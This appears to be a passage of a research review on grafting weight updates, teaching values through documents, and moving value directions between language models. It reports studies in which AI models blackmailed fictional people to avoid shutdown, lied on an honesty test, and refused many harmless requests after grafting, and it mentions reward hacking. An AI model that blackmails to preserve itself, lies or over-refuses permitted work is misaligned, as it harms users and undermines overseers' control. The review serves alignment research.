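Unguided grafts don't always help. In *GIFT*, Ruan, Du and colleagues (2026) trained base models on 2,000 worked solutions to mathematics problems and found that unguided grafts lowered the scores of Qwen2.5 models at all six sizes tested, from 0.5 to 32 billion weights. On Qwen3-8B, the unguided graft gained 0.9 points on average in the experiments by Wu and colleagues but lost 2.0 in those by Ruan and colleagues. The host was the same, so the difference must come from the training data, the training settings or the tests.

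GIFT brings the post-trained model into the training of the update. For each token in the training answers, the researchers record q, the probability that the post-trained model gives to that token. They then train the base model with the loss

loss = the sum over tokens of q × (−log p)

where p is the base model's own probability. A token with a q of 0.9 counts nine times as much as an equally surprising token with a q of 0.1. In ordinary training, tokens that the post-trained model found unlikely supplied 79.7% of the total loss, and the weighting cut this to 29.6%. Using the base model's own confidence as the weight brought Qwen2.5-7B only to 41.0, slightly below its unmodified score, so the guidance has to come from the host.

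| Host and test | Unmodified | Direct training | Plain graft | GIFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, 19 benchmarks | 68.0 | 65.7 | 69.4 | not tested |
| Qwen3-14B, 19 benchmarks | 74.6 | 73.4 | 75.9 | not tested |
| Llama 3.1 8B, mathematics | 16.8 | 8.9 | 18.0 | 22.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | 41.3 | 21.2 | 38.0 | 42.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, medicine | 62.6 | 57.3 | 65.1 | 68.8 |

Neither Shadow-FT nor GIFT measured the models' values. GIFT's weighting would probably work poorly for grafting a false belief. If the documents claim that cakes bake at 450°F, the post-trained model would assign a low probability to the token "450", so that token would have little effect on the training.

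### One adapter at every stage of OLMo-3

Training on an earlier checkpoint may protect a model, and Nutter and colleagues used OLMo-3-32B to test how early that checkpoint has to be. OLMo-3-32B is an open model whose developers released checkpoints from each stage of training. Two branches of post-training start from the same mid-trained checkpoint. The Instruct branch produces a model that answers directly, and the Think branch produces one that reasons before answering. Each branch goes through supervised fine-tuning, then preference optimization with DPO, then reinforcement learning.

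The team trained seven adapters on the same synthetic documents, which describe an AI system with a strong concern for animal welfare. They trained one on the shared mid-trained checkpoint, before any instruction tuning. On each of the two branches, they trained one after supervised fine-tuning, one after DPO and one on the final model. They then added each adapter to every checkpoint of its branch, including two intermediate reinforcement-learning checkpoints on the Think branch.

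Only the adapter trained before instruction tuning preserved the models' coherence. The table shows results for the two final checkpoints, with scores multiplied by 100. Separation is the average probability the model gives to real things being real, minus the average it gives to invented things being real, so a fall in separation means reality drift.

| Final checkpoint and measure | Unmodified | Adapter trained before instruction tuning | Three adapters trained later |
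|---|---|---|---|
| Instruct, μ-decisiveness | 61.3 | 63.4 | 31.9 to 44.2 |
| Instruct, separation | 72.1 | 69.5 | 41.8 to 48.7 |
| Think, μ-decisiveness | 33.2 | 35.3 | 18.0 to 21.6 |
| Think, separation | 34.8 | 32.0 | 18.1 to 20.3 |

The results were similar on the earlier checkpoints, taken after supervised fine-tuning and after DPO. The early adapter left μ-decisiveness unchanged or raised it by up to 2.9 points, while the other adapters lowered it by 14 to 27 points.

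How much an adapter damaged the model depended on whether it was trained before or after the model learned to follow instructions, not on whether it was moved to a different checkpoint. The adapter trained after supervised fine-tuning still caused heavy damage when added to the final checkpoint, even though it had started closer to that checkpoint than the early adapter had.

The graft also had less of its intended effect. The team measured expression by giving each model 200 prompts designed to bring out the behavior and having a language model grade the answers on six yes-or-no questions. The next table compares the graft with direct training on each final checkpoint. The documents attribute the behavior to a fictional AI system from a fictional laboratory, and the belief scores measure whether the model treats the system and the laboratory as real. Over-refusal is the share of harmless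 requests that the model refuses because they resemble harmful ones.

| Measure | Instruct: unmodified | Instruct: graft | Instruct: direct | Think: unmodified | Think: graft | Think: direct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expression | not given | 42.4 | 57.0 | not given | 51.0 | 55.1 |
| Belief, from answer probabilities | 24.4 | 48.3 | 92.6 | 45.3 | 73.7 | 88.6 |
| Belief, from judged replies | 0 | 0 | 90 | 0 | 10 | 100 |
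| MMLU-Pro (general knowledge) | 66.3 | 67.3 | 61.7 | 70.2 | 72.3 | 69.3 |
| Over-refusal | 3.2 | 3.6 | 10.8 | 4.4 | 9.6 | 12.0 |

The graft barely installed the belief in the final Instruct model. The expression score of 42.4 may overstate the graft's effect, since an unmodified Qwen3-14B averaged 24.5 on the same kind of test across four behaviors.

This weakens the main result, because a graft that has little effect will also do little harm. It probably doesn't explain the whole result, though. On the Think branch, the graft produced the behavior to within about 4 points of direct training and still avoided all of the loss in μ-decisiveness. In a separate experiment with false facts, Nutter and colleagues stopped direct training once it had installed the beliefs about as strongly as the graft, and the graft still kept much more of the host's decisiveness. The OLMo experiment has no such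 matched comparison and covers only one behavior.

### Are beliefs independent of post-training?

Nutter and colleagues suggest that grafting works because knowledge learned from documents is "largely orthogonal to what post-training changes". They infer this from the success of the grafts.

In geometry, two updates are orthogonal if they point in perpendicular directions, but perpendicular updates can still interact. In the toy model, one update changes only w1 and the other changes only w2, so they are exactly perpendicular, yet they still produce the extra 1. Perpendicular updates would also be unsurprising in a large language model, because almost any two unrelated directions in a space with billions of dimensions are close to perpendicular. Orthogonality is therefore a useful explanation only if it means that the effects of the two updates are independent.

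The OLMo results offer some support for independence. One adapter, trained once, left coherence nearly intact on both branches and after every kind of post-training. If the adapter interfered strongly with post-training, it should have reduced coherence in at least some of those checkpoints.

Real mid-training provides a more direct test. If the effects were independent, a grafted model would behave almost exactly like one trained on the documents before post-training. Nutter and colleagues built both from Qwen3-14B's base model, again using the animal-welfare documents. This time they updated all the weights and ran their own post-training on 200,000 examples. The control in the table is a model mid-trained only on ordinary text. They added the graft to this model and also used it as the starting point for direct training. Scores are again multiplied by 100.

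| Measure | Control | Real mid-training | Graft | Direct training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expression | 28.6 | 45.9 | 72.4 | 65.8 |
| μ-decisiveness | 17.6 | 16.3 | 14.3 | 10.8 |
| GSM8K | 81.8 | 91.8 | 64.5 | 2.5 |
| Over-refusal | 5.0 | 7.4 | 31.8 | 47.0 |

The graft did less damage than direct training, but the grafted model was a poor match for the mid-trained one. It refused more than four times as many harmless requests and expressed the behavior far more strongly, overshooting by more than the directly trained model did. This is probably because post-training weakened the behavior in the mid-trained model, whereas the graft added it after post-training had finished, which is a large interaction between the update and post-training. The gap could be larger or smaller in other models, because the control that received the graft was unusually indecisive and 200,000 examples are only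 a fraction of what a commercial developer uses.

Updates learned from conversations are even harder to reconcile with the idea that updates are independent of post-training. A grafted update trained on harmful advice in chat format had almost no effect at serving strength 1 and needed more than twice that strength to work. If beliefs are independent of post-training, that may be because they are learned from documents, while chat data trains the same behavior that post-training does.

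Researchers could measure the interaction by scoring four models, namely the base and post-trained versions, each with and without the update:

interaction = score(P + Δ) − score(P) − score(B + Δ) + score(B)

In the toy model, the interaction is 4 − 2 − 2 + 1 = 1. Suppose the update raises a belief score from 10 to 90 on the base model but only from 10 to 40 on the post-trained model. The interaction is 40 − 10 − 90 + 10 = −50. Values near zero for many beliefs and hosts would support the explanation, and values like −50 would refute it. The score would have to be one that a base model can produce, such as the probability that it finishes a sentence with "real" instead of "fictional".

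Another explanation doesn't require beliefs to be independent of anything. Training an assistant on plain documents may push it back towards merely continuing text, which would undo part of its post-training. The base model has no post-training to undo, so its update would contain no such push. This fits the large early gradients that Wu and colleagues saw in the post-trained model, although they trained on instructions, not documents. Researchers could test this explanation. If it is right, the update from direct training, Δ′, should point partly against P − B, and removing that part should restore much of the lost coherence. If it did, grafting's advantage would come from avoiding a fault in direct training.

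Even if beliefs turn out to be independent of post-training, the effects of some other training will not be. Nutter and colleagues give the example of training that suppresses reward hacking, in which a model finds ways to score well without doing the task properly. Such training can only suppress the behavior if the model already shows it. If a graft adds the behavior afterward, that training never acted on it, so the model could behave very differently from how it would after real mid-training and post-training.

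## Grafting values taught through documents

Before post-training begins, a developer can train the base model on documents that state the values its assistant should have and give reasons for them. Researchers call this constitutional mid-training when the documents come from a constitution, which is the developer's written account of the model's intended character. If a graft could predict the outcome, the developer would not need to run a full round of post-training for each new set of documents. Nutter and colleagues made such grafts for two models, and both models expressed the intended value far more strongly with the graft than after real mid-training.

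### How documents change a model's values

In *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic investigated why Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed people in fictional scenarios to avoid being shut down. Most of the models' safety training was ordinary chat. The researchers concluded that when a model had to act on its own with tools, it fell back on expectations about AIs that it had learned in pre-training, probably largely from science fiction. In a related test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

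To change those expectations, the team trained a base model on 14 million tokens of generated stories about AIs that act in line with Claude's constitution, and then on ordinary chat transcripts. The stories did not target blackmail, yet the model misbehaved significantly less often than one trained without them. Training on a larger collection combining stories with documents about the constitution cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The improvement from this kind of training persisted through reinforcement learning.

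Training on documents also taught models the constitution better than training on conversations with the same content, especially on tests of factual recall. Kutasov and colleagues suggest that models usually learn facts from documents, whereas training a model to answer questions with unfamiliar facts may teach it that the assistant makes things up. This is convenient for grafting, because updates learned from documents have transferred more easily than updates learned from chat.

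Fine-tuning examples often fit several underlying values. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) proposes using documents to settle which one the model learns. These documents discuss the model spec, which is the developer's description of how its model should behave. In one experiment, the fine-tuning examples express a liking for cream cheese. The documents connect that liking with either affordability or America, and the researchers look at which broader value the model adopts.

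Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, repeated this experiment as closely as they could on six models and got mixed results. The America documents made models more pro-American, but in three of the six the effect was stronger without the cream-cheese examples than with them. In two models, the affordability documents followed by the examples did no better than the examples alone. The documents seem to have shifted some values directly but did little to guide what the models learned from the examples. A graft can carry such a shift, but it can't guide post-training that the host has already finished.

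The team also built its own test, set in an invented world where an AI assigns crews to trading voyages and can either follow a charter of fairness rules or pick the cheapest crew. The researchers trained GLM-4.5-Air, an open model with about 110 billion weights, on 190 million tokens of text about the charter. They then fine-tuned it on 8,192 assignments in which the charter and the lowest price led to the same choice. When the two later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time, compared with 37% for a control trained on unrelated text.

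The effect was weaker for rules that appeared only in the documents. In another run, the fine-tuning examples followed the charter even where it conflicted with price, but they covered only five of its seven rules. The charter documents raised compliance with the other two from 19% to 53%. The gain was smaller when the documents described those two rules without worked examples.

### An animal-welfare value in Qwen3-14B

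Nutter and colleagues used concern for animals as the value in their comparison with real mid-training. Their documents are letters, news articles and reports about PRISM-4, a fictional AI that even withholds information from users who seem to be harming animals, so they are more like a character study than a constitution. The mid-trained model was trained on 13.6 million tokens of these documents and the same amount of educational web text, while the control was trained only on web text. Post-training did not include reinforcement learning.

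The test of expression covers decisions as well as tone. One of its six questions is whether the answer put animals' welfare above the user's goals for efficiency, cost or scheduling, and another is whether this changed the recommendation. The table compares the four main models with a gentler version of direct training.

| Model | Expression | Grade-school mathematics | μ-decisiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
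| Control | 29 | 82% | 18 |
| Real mid-training | 46 | 92% | 16 |
| Graft | 72 | 65% | 14 |
| Direct training | 66 | 3% | 11 |
| Direct training at a fifth of the learning rate | 57 | 87% | not given |

Mid-training raised expression by 17 points over the control, and the graft raised it by 44. The graft also changed refusals, which mid-training barely affected. The control and the mid-trained model each refused 82% of unsafe requests, while the grafted model refused 94%. That increase would be welcome by itself, but the grafted model also refused many more harmless requests. This added caution was an unintended change in values, on top of the intended one.

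The last row of the table weakens the case for grafting here. Direct training ruined the model's mathematics only at higher learning rates. At the lowest rate, the directly trained model was closer to the mid-trained one than the graft was, in both mathematics and expression. Nutter and colleagues treat the lower expression as a drawback of the lowest rate, but it is an advantage for someone trying to predict what mid-training would do. However, the result comes from a single training run, and a graft served at a strength below 1 might also come closer to the mid-trained model.

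### A constitution grafted onto Nemotron

The second experiment used much larger models and an actual constitution. For *Constitutional Midtraining* (2026), Cho, Tice and colleagues trained versions of Nemotron Super, an NVIDIA model with 120 billion weights. They mid-trained one version on equal parts constitutional documents and general text, and a control on general text only. Both then went through supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The mid-training alone covered about a billion tokens and used 88 high-end processors. Nutter and colleagues worked with a version whose documents included passages of reasoning.

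An anchored graft started with the fine-tuned control and added the difference between the constitutional model and the control, both taken before supervised fine-tuning. A second graft also included the change that reinforcement learning had made to the control.

Their main measure was a blackmail test from *Agentic Misalignment* (Lynch, Wright and colleagues, 2025). The model acts as an email assistant in a fictional company. It learns from the messages that it is about to be shut down and that the person responsible is having an affair. The table gives the share of runs in which the model threatened to reveal the affair to avoid being shut down. Its first row comes from Cho and colleagues.

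| Stage | Control | Mid-trained | Graft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before supervised fine-tuning | 19% | 0% | none made |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 37% | 31.5% | 1.2% |
| After reinforcement learning | 45% | 32.5% | 0.2% |

In 400 runs per model, one graft blackmailed about five times and the other once. After supervised fine-tuning, the mid-trained model did 5.5 points better than the control, a gap that chance alone could produce. After reinforcement learning, the gap was 12.5 points, which is too large to attribute to chance. Mid-training therefore had a lasting but modest effect.

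Post-training weakened the constitution's influence, and it also more than doubled the blackmail rate in the control, which was never trained on the constitution. After supervised fine-tuning, the grafted model's rate was far below 18%, which is what it would have been if the graft had only lowered the control's rate by 19 percentage points, as mid-training did before post-training.

The graft's preferences became less consistent, with a μ-decisiveness of 54 after supervised fine-tuning, compared with 62 for the control. The mid-trained model scored 57, so more than half of this loss also occurred with real mid-training. The graft was also slightly worse than the control at calling tools, which the model needs to send a threatening email. But the drop was at most about 4 points, far too small to explain why the blackmail nearly disappeared.

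The graft also had the highest average on three other alignment tests, with 98 compared to 94 for the mid-trained model and 93 for the control. But on one of these tests, which measures whether a model stays aligned when a user pushes back, the graft scored above the control and the mid-trained model scored below it. The scores were 98.1% for the graft, 90.0% for the control and 86.2% for the mid-trained model. A developer who used the graft to predict the effect of real mid-training would have expected an improvement on this test instead of the small decline that occurred.

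The results for honesty were similar. The mid-trained model lied on 14.7% of the questions in MASK, a test of whether models say what they believe, compared with 21.3% for the control and 22.7% for the graft. Each model answered only 75 of these questions, so the mid-trained model's apparent improvement over the control is a difference of five answers. Whether or not that improvement is real, the graft did not show it.

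### What a graft predicts about mid-training

On the main measure in each experiment, the graft moved the model in the same direction as mid-training, but much further. A developer could reasonably use grafting to test whether a set of documents pushes a model toward a value, but not to estimate how much of that effect would remain in the finished model.

Nutter and colleagues attribute the difference to erosion during post-training, which doesn't affect a graft because the graft is added afterward. The Qwen experiment supports this explanation, because direct training in that experiment also came after post-training and also overshot. The Nemotron experiment provides no similar evidence, because the team couldn't train a model of that size directly.

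Grafts can also undershoot. Baines and colleagues trained the base version of Google's Gemma 4 31B on documents about "Python 4", an invented programming language, and added the resulting update to the public post-trained model. The grafted model solved none of the test problems in that language and rarely used its rules. Models that had learned the language in ordinary mid-training followed many of the rules before seeing any worked solutions.

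These are coding rules rather than values, and the comparison is uneven because the graft's host had been through Google's full post-training, while the mid-trained models had received only light instruction tuning. Still, a developer who discarded every set of documents whose graft had no effect might lose some that would have worked in mid-training.

### Whether a grafted value survives further training

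The graft with the 0.2% blackmail rate "after reinforcement learning" contains a change that reinforcement learning made to the control. Nutter and colleagues did not run reinforcement learning or supervised fine-tuning on the graft itself, so the result doesn't show that the grafted value can withstand reinforcement learning.

There is some reason to expect a value learned from documents to survive later training. *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) and *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) both cite evidence that behavior learned in pre-training is harder to train away than behavior learned in fine-tuning. Grafting uses the same kind of text as pre-training, but far less of it.

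The Nemotron results suggest the opposite. The graft and the mid-trained model started from the same change to the base weights, and most of that change's effect on blackmail disappeared when the mid-trained model went through post-training. Similar training after grafting would probably shrink the effect too. The weights don't record the order in which updates were added, so adding the value last gives it no special protection. Whether the value lasts probably depends more on what the next round of training rewards.

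In *Helpfulness Hurts*, Seawell, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) tested how much the subject of later training affects a value taught through documents. They started with a Llama 3.1 8B model mid-trained on 3,000 synthetic documents about compassion for animals. It scored 60.2% on English questions about the treatment of animals. Fine-tuning on 5,000 examples of general helpfulness lowered the score to 35.7%. When the model was fine-tuned on 5,000 coding examples instead, it scored 65.2%, not significantly different from its starting score.

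With reinforcement learning, the scores were 15.4% after helpfulness training and 30.3% after coding training. These scores cover questions in many languages, on which the starting model would have scored about 44%, judging by its separate results for English and other languages. Coding data therefore did not preserve the value under every kind of training.

Seawell and colleagues interpret the drop after helpfulness training as erosion of the value taught in mid-training. But they did not give the same helpfulness training to a model that had not been trained on the compassion documents. Helpfulness training also lowered scores on a broader English test of moral reasoning, from 58.0% to 46.4%. Some of the drop they attribute to erosion may therefore reflect a general change in how the model answers moral questions.

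Baines and colleagues come closest to testing a grafted value directly. They trained the base version of Gemma 4 26B on the charter documents, added the update to the public post-trained model, and then trained the graft further on crew assignments. The table shows how often the grafted model followed the charter when a cheaper crew was available. The control is a graft made from unrelated text.

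| Further training | Charter graft | Control graft |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26% | 17% |
| Assignments where charter and price agree | 40% | 20% |
| The same, with 2% of examples favoring price over the charter | 29% | 20% |
| Assignments that always follow the charter | 98% | 96% |

The grafted value became stronger after fine-tuning on compatible examples. A small number of contrary examples then removed about half of its advantage over the control. The advantage for the compatible examples is 34% in the study's main text but 20 points in its full results. The charter graft also learned from 190 million tokens and the control from only 50 million, so the two are not perfectly matched.

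Reinforcement learning on the same compatible assignments weakened the value more. When the models answered without reasoning, the charter graft's advantage was only 8%, and both grafts mostly chose the cheapest crew. With reasoning, the charter graft had a moderate advantage before reinforcement learning and a slightly smaller one afterward. The charter graft sometimes quoted the charter word for word in its reasoning but still picked the cheapest crew.

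Real mid-training didn't protect the value from contrary examples either. In GLM-4.5-Air, charter-following fell from 90% to 13% when 164 of the 8,192 fine-tuning examples were changed to favor the cheapest crew. Nutter and colleagues also put some models with grafted beliefs through a second stage of training. One method for this stage left the beliefs nearly intact and another removed much of them, with a similar pattern in directly trained models. These results suggest that a grafted value is about as vulnerable to later training as one installed in other ways, though none of these experiments put a graft and a mid-trained version of the same model through the same further training.

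Such a comparison would have to measure what the models decide as well as what they say. The two GLM models that followed the charter 90% and 13% of the time knew its rules about equally well and, when asked, expressed a similar preference for following rules over making a profit.

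## Isolating a value preference in the weights and transferring it

Training a model on documents about a fictional AI produces a weight update that contains the AI's name, its history and the style of the documents as well as a value. Agarwal and Choudhury tried to find the part of an update that holds only a preference between two values and reverse that part without retraining. This worked for single pairs of values in two small Llama models, but they could not combine two preferences into a third.

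### Forced-choice dilemmas

Each of the 12,000 dilemmas describes a person with two options that serve different values. A third of the dilemmas set honesty against justice, a third justice against autonomy, and a third autonomy against honesty. The correct option depends on which value ranks higher, so researchers can use the same dilemmas to train either preference by swapping the answer key.

GPT-4o wrote the dilemmas from a list of 20 settings, such as family, healthcare and the workplace, and Google Translate translated them into Hindi, Arabic, Spanish and Chinese. Spot checks found options that didn't fit their value or had the wrong label, so the researchers had a Gemini model check the whole set. It proposed edits to 4,055 dilemmas, about a third. Some ambiguity remains even in the published dilemma about the sibling who lies about homework. The story presents keeping the secret as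 fair, but the explanation of the answer treats it as respect for autonomy.

Without any training, OpenAI's GPT-5 mini already favored some values over others on these dilemmas. In English, it chose honesty over justice 57% of the time, and each of these over autonomy about 70% of the time. Telling it which value to prefer usually worked, but not always. In Hindi, it chose honesty over justice 64.5% of the time with no instruction and 61.8% when told always to value honesty more.

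The two Llama 3.2 models, with 1 billion and 3 billion weights, initially showed no preferences and mostly picked whichever option came first. Agarwal and Choudhury trained an adapter for each ranking on 3,200 dilemmas, and the models then gave the intended answer on more than 98% of new dilemmas. To check that the models had learned more than GPT-4o's phrasing, six colleagues wrote 60 further dilemmas, 20 for each pair of values. The fine-tuned models scored above 90% on these. This is good evidence that the preference generalizes, but a rough measure of how well, because each answer in a set of 20 changes the score by five percentage points.

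### Why subtracting the whole update failed

In the original work on task arithmetic, subtracting an update trained on toxic comments made GPT-2 less toxic. Agarwal and Choudhury tried the same method to make a model put justice before honesty, but subtracting the update that had taught it the opposite made the model produce garbage.

Their explanation is that the update had taught the model which value to prefer and also how to do the task at all, which meant reading two options and replying with a single letter, so subtracting the update reversed both.

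Personality adapters support this explanation, because reversing the whole adapter does work. In *Persona Cartography*, Baines, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2026) trained adapters that raise or lower a trait. The responses of Google's Gemma 3 27B become increasingly frustrated when it is given an impossible puzzle. Multiplying the adapter that raises neuroticism by −1 reduced this frustration about as well as an adapter trained to lower neuroticism. Because the models could already follow instructions before this training, the adapters probably contained little basic instruction-following to reverse. The training method may have helped too, because one teacher model wrote both the preferred and the rejected responses, so any style they shared would have tended to cancel out.

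### Separating the preference from the instruction-following

The algorithm needs three updates that all start from the same model. One is the update to be reversed, U. The other two, D₁ and D₂, teach opposite preferences about a different pair of values. If U teaches "honesty before justice", for example, D₁ and D₂ can teach "justice before autonomy" and "autonomy before justice".

1. Average the opposed updates to estimate instruction-following: I = ½(D₁ + D₂). Both updates teach the model how to answer, so that part survives. Their preferences point in opposite directions and cancel.
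2. Calculate how much of I the update U contains: a = (U · I) / (I · I). The dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results.
3. Remove that amount, which leaves the preference: V = U − aI.
4. Add the instruction-following to the host and subtract the preference: new weights = host + γ₁I − γ₂V. The numbers γ₁ and γ₂ are separate serving strengths for the two parts.

The table works through an invented example with three weights.

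| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Opposed updates, D₁ and D₂ | | (3, 1, 0) and (3, −1, 0) |
| Instruction-following, I | half their sum | (3, 0, 0) |
| Update to reverse, U | | (2, 0, 2) |
| Amount of I in U, a | (2×3 + 0×0 + 2×0) / (3×3) | 2/3 |
| Preference, V | (2, 0, 2) − 2/3 × (3, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 2) |
| Change to the host when γ₁ = γ₂ = 0.5 | 0.5 × (3, 0, 0) − 0.5 × (0, 0, 2) | (1.5, 0, −1) |

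Subtracting the whole update would have changed the host by (−2, 0, −2). Like the algorithm, this lowers the third weight, which reverses the preference. But it also lowers the first weight, which makes the host worse at answering in this example, while the algorithm raises that weight.

The average removes the preference completely only if the opposed updates shift it by equal amounts in opposite directions. If the updates were (3, 1, 0) and (3, −0.4, 0), the average would be (3, 0.3, 0), and a little of the preference between justice and autonomy would get into the host. The choice of opposed pair made little difference to the results, so this leftover was probably small.

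The researchers tried many combinations of γ₁ and γ₂ on 400 development dilemmas and kept the best, which usually had values between 0.3 and 0.8. Step 3 makes V perpendicular to I whatever the model has learned, so these moderate values are not a sign that preferences are largely orthogonal to instruction-following, although Agarwal and Choudhury take them as one.

*Steering Language Models with Weight Arithmetic* isolates a behavior more directly by subtracting one opposed update from the other. In the example, (3, 1, 0) − (3, −1, 0) = (0, 2, 0), which contains no instruction-following. This requires training a model on each side of the preference. The algorithm can reverse a preference when nobody has trained the opposite one, but it saves only two of the six training runs needed for three pairs of values, and those two would take little extra work because swapping the answer key supplies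 their data. The algorithm is more interesting as evidence about how a model stores a preference.

### How well the reversed preference worked

Agarwal and Choudhury report the accuracy of each reversed model as a percentage of the accuracy that ordinary fine-tuning achieves. The 3-billion-weight model retained at least 97% of that accuracy for every pair of values and every language, except for honesty and justice in Hindi, where it retained 85%. The smaller model retained at least 93% for justice and autonomy and at least 80% for the other two pairs. Results on the human-written dilemmas were comparable.

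These percentages make the weaker results look better than they are. Guessing between two options gives 50% accuracy, which counts as retaining 51% of the fine-tuned model's 98%. A model that retains 80% answers about 78% of the dilemmas as intended. That is 28 points better than guessing, compared with 48 points for ordinary fine-tuning, so the arithmetic recovered only about three-fifths of the benefit of training. The 3-billion-weight model's results are strong by either measure.

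This is a clear case of intended transfer, but the experiment could hardly have detected the other two effects, accidental changes and reduced consistency, because the hosts had no preferences to start with. The accuracy scores also cover only the pair of values that each edit was meant to reverse. A larger model with established preferences would be a harder test, because reversing its ranking of honesty and justice might also change its answers about justice and autonomy.

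### Why two preferences did not make a third

A model that puts honesty before justice and justice before autonomy should also put honesty before autonomy. Agarwal and Choudhury tried to produce this third preference by combining the vectors for the first two. They searched extensively for the right proportions, but the answers stayed close to random. The angles between the preference vectors were above 80°, which they described as nearly orthogonal.

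A simple model shows why right angles would be a problem. Suppose the weights had a separate direction for each value, called h for honesty, j for justice and a for autonomy, all of equal length and perpendicular to one another. "Honesty before justice" would be h − j, and "justice before autonomy" would be j − a. Adding them gives

(h − j) + (j − a) = h − a

which is "honesty before autonomy". The sum works because justice appears once with a minus sign and once with a plus sign. For the same reason, the two preference vectors would be 120° apart, not 90°. If the measured vectors really are close to perpendicular, they have no such shared part to cancel. Training seems to have given the model a separate rule for each kind of dilemma instead of a place for each value on a common scale.

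The angles alone are weak evidence for this, because the study gives no baseline angle. Two adapters trained on the same preference from different random starting points might also be nearly perpendicular, since most pairs of directions are when there are so many weights. Ambiguous dilemmas like the one about homework could also make justice and autonomy harder to tell apart, and so make chaining harder. But chaining failed whatever the cause, since the answers were near random. To give a model a full ranking of ten values with this method, someone would have to train a preference for each of the 45 pairs.

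The failure may not apply to larger models. The largest models that Mazeika and colleagues tested rarely made circular choices, so they behave as if they had a common scale. It is not known whether that scale is stored in a form that weight arithmetic can edit.

### Moving a value between models as a direction

All the updates in these experiments start from the same checkpoint. In *ConTrans*, Dong, Wu and colleagues (2024) moved values between models of different sizes by working with activations instead of weights. Activations are the lists of numbers a model calculates at each layer as it reads text. A concept such as honesty often corresponds to a direction in these activations, and adding that direction to them makes the model express the concept more strongly.

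To extract the direction, the researchers run pairs of contrasting texts through the donor. For honesty, they take questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around popular misconceptions, and precede each with an instruction to pretend to be either an honest or a dishonest person. They record the activations at the last token of each text and subtract the dishonest average from the honest average. They don't use the correct answers in this step.

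The donor and the host may have different numbers of activations per layer, so Dong and colleagues have to convert the direction. They run the same texts through both models and find the matrix F that predicts the host's activations from the donor's with the least squared error. They then multiply the donor's direction v by F and add the result to the host's activations at a chosen strength.

Suppose the donor has two activations, which average (2, 5) on honest texts and (1, 3) on dishonest ones. The direction is the difference, (1, 2). If F maps the donor's first activation to (1, 0, 1) in the host and its second to (0, 1, 0), the converted direction is 1 × (1, 0, 1) + 2 × (0, 1, 0) = (1, 2, 1). At a strength of 0.5, the host's activations change by (0.5, 1, 0.5). This leaves the weights unchanged, but storing (0.5, 1, 0.5) as a constant added to the layer's output would make the graft permanent.

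The donors in the main tests were instruction-tuned models with 7 billion weights, and the hosts were larger base models from the same series. The table gives some of the results. Toxic replies are responses to prompts meant to elicit prejudice, and for these the researchers used a fairness direction.

| Host and test | Unmodified host | With the donor's direction | Instruction-tuned version of the host |
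|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 13B, TruthfulQA accuracy | 17.9% | 36.5% | 36.8% |
| LLaMA 2 70B, TruthfulQA accuracy | 22.1% | 33.9% | 30.2% |
| Code LLaMA 70B, TruthfulQA accuracy | 19.6% | 33.4% | 23.7% |
| LLaMA 2 13B, toxic replies | 91.8% | 34.1% | 0.1% |
| LLaMA 2 70B, toxic replies | 90.6% | 39.9% | 0.0% |

The transplanted direction matched or beat instruction tuning on truthfulness in these three models but was far less effective against toxic replies. Applying it more strongly could eliminate them but made the text incoherent. At the strengths the researchers used, the host models predicted ordinary text almost as well as before.

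These tests measure a tendency, not a ranking of values. A model does well on TruthfulQA if it gives the true answer a higher probability than the popular misconception, and that depends on knowledge as well as honesty. The test includes no conflicts between honesty and justice or autonomy, so the results don't show how the host would resolve one of the dilemmas.

The choice of donor mattered greatly. An honesty direction from the 7-billion-weight base version of LLaMA 2 raised the 13-billion-weight model only to 25.1%, while the direction from the instruction-tuned version raised it to 36.5%. When Dong and colleagues tried five instruction-tuned donors on the original LLaMA 7B, its accuracy rose from 17.6% to between 21.4% and 30.2%. They attribute the differences to how closely each donor's pre-training resembled the host's. But the best donor was also the most truthful of the five, and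 two others with the same pre-training did only slightly better than Google's unrelated Gemma.

The host also has to have the concept already. In a test with emotions, two very small models neither benefited from a transplanted direction nor supplied a useful one, and their activations did not separate the emotions. Dong and colleagues conclude that the method may only push a host along a direction it already has. If so, it could strengthen a value that the host represents weakly but couldn't introduce a new one, whereas training on documents can.

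Other teams have confirmed that directions can move between models, with some loss. *Cross-model Transferability among Large Language Models on the Platonic Representations of Concepts* (2025) reports that the conversion can be fitted on texts unrelated to the concept. In *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (2025), directions from Llama 3 models with 1 and 3 billion weights mostly affected the 8-billion-weight model much as its own directions did. *Atlas-Alignment* (2025) found that converted directions scored 5.6 points lower than the host's own on how faithfully they produced the concept. Some directions can fail completely even when the average score is good. In *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025), transferred directions for switching the language of a model's replies worked well for some languages and poorly for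 others.

### Whether one value can move alone

If the directions for two values overlap, strengthening one value also strengthens the other. A push of size s along one direction moves the activations by s × cos θ along the other, where θ is the angle between them. This movement is zero at 90°, 17% of the push at 80°, and half of it at 60°. *Stable and Explainable Personality Trait Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) proves, under simplifying assumptions, that subtracting one trait leaves another intact when their directions are perpendicular, and that subtraction becomes harder as the directions align.

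A psychologist would expect some spillover. In Shalom Schwartz's theory of human values, compatible values sit close together on a circle and conflicting ones sit on opposite sides, so a person who cares more about achievement tends to care more about power too. In *Steering Geometry*, Abootorabi, Saghafian and colleagues (2026) tested whether directions for 20 values in language models follow this pattern. The theory predicts a similarity of 0.95 between neighboring values and −1 between opposite ones.

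The similarities between directions extracted from contrasting texts correlated with the prediction at up to 0.51 in the base version of Qwen3.5-9B and up to 0.33 in the instruction-tuned version. Directions found by optimizing the model's output directly showed almost no such pattern, even though they changed the intended value about as well. Steering toward one value strengthened compatible values and weakened opposing ones more reliably when the directions were closer to the human pattern. Testing only the intended value would therefore miss this difference between the methods. Fine-tuning on one-letter answers, as Agarwal and Choudhury did, also optimizes the output directly, so its side effects on other values may be hard to predict.

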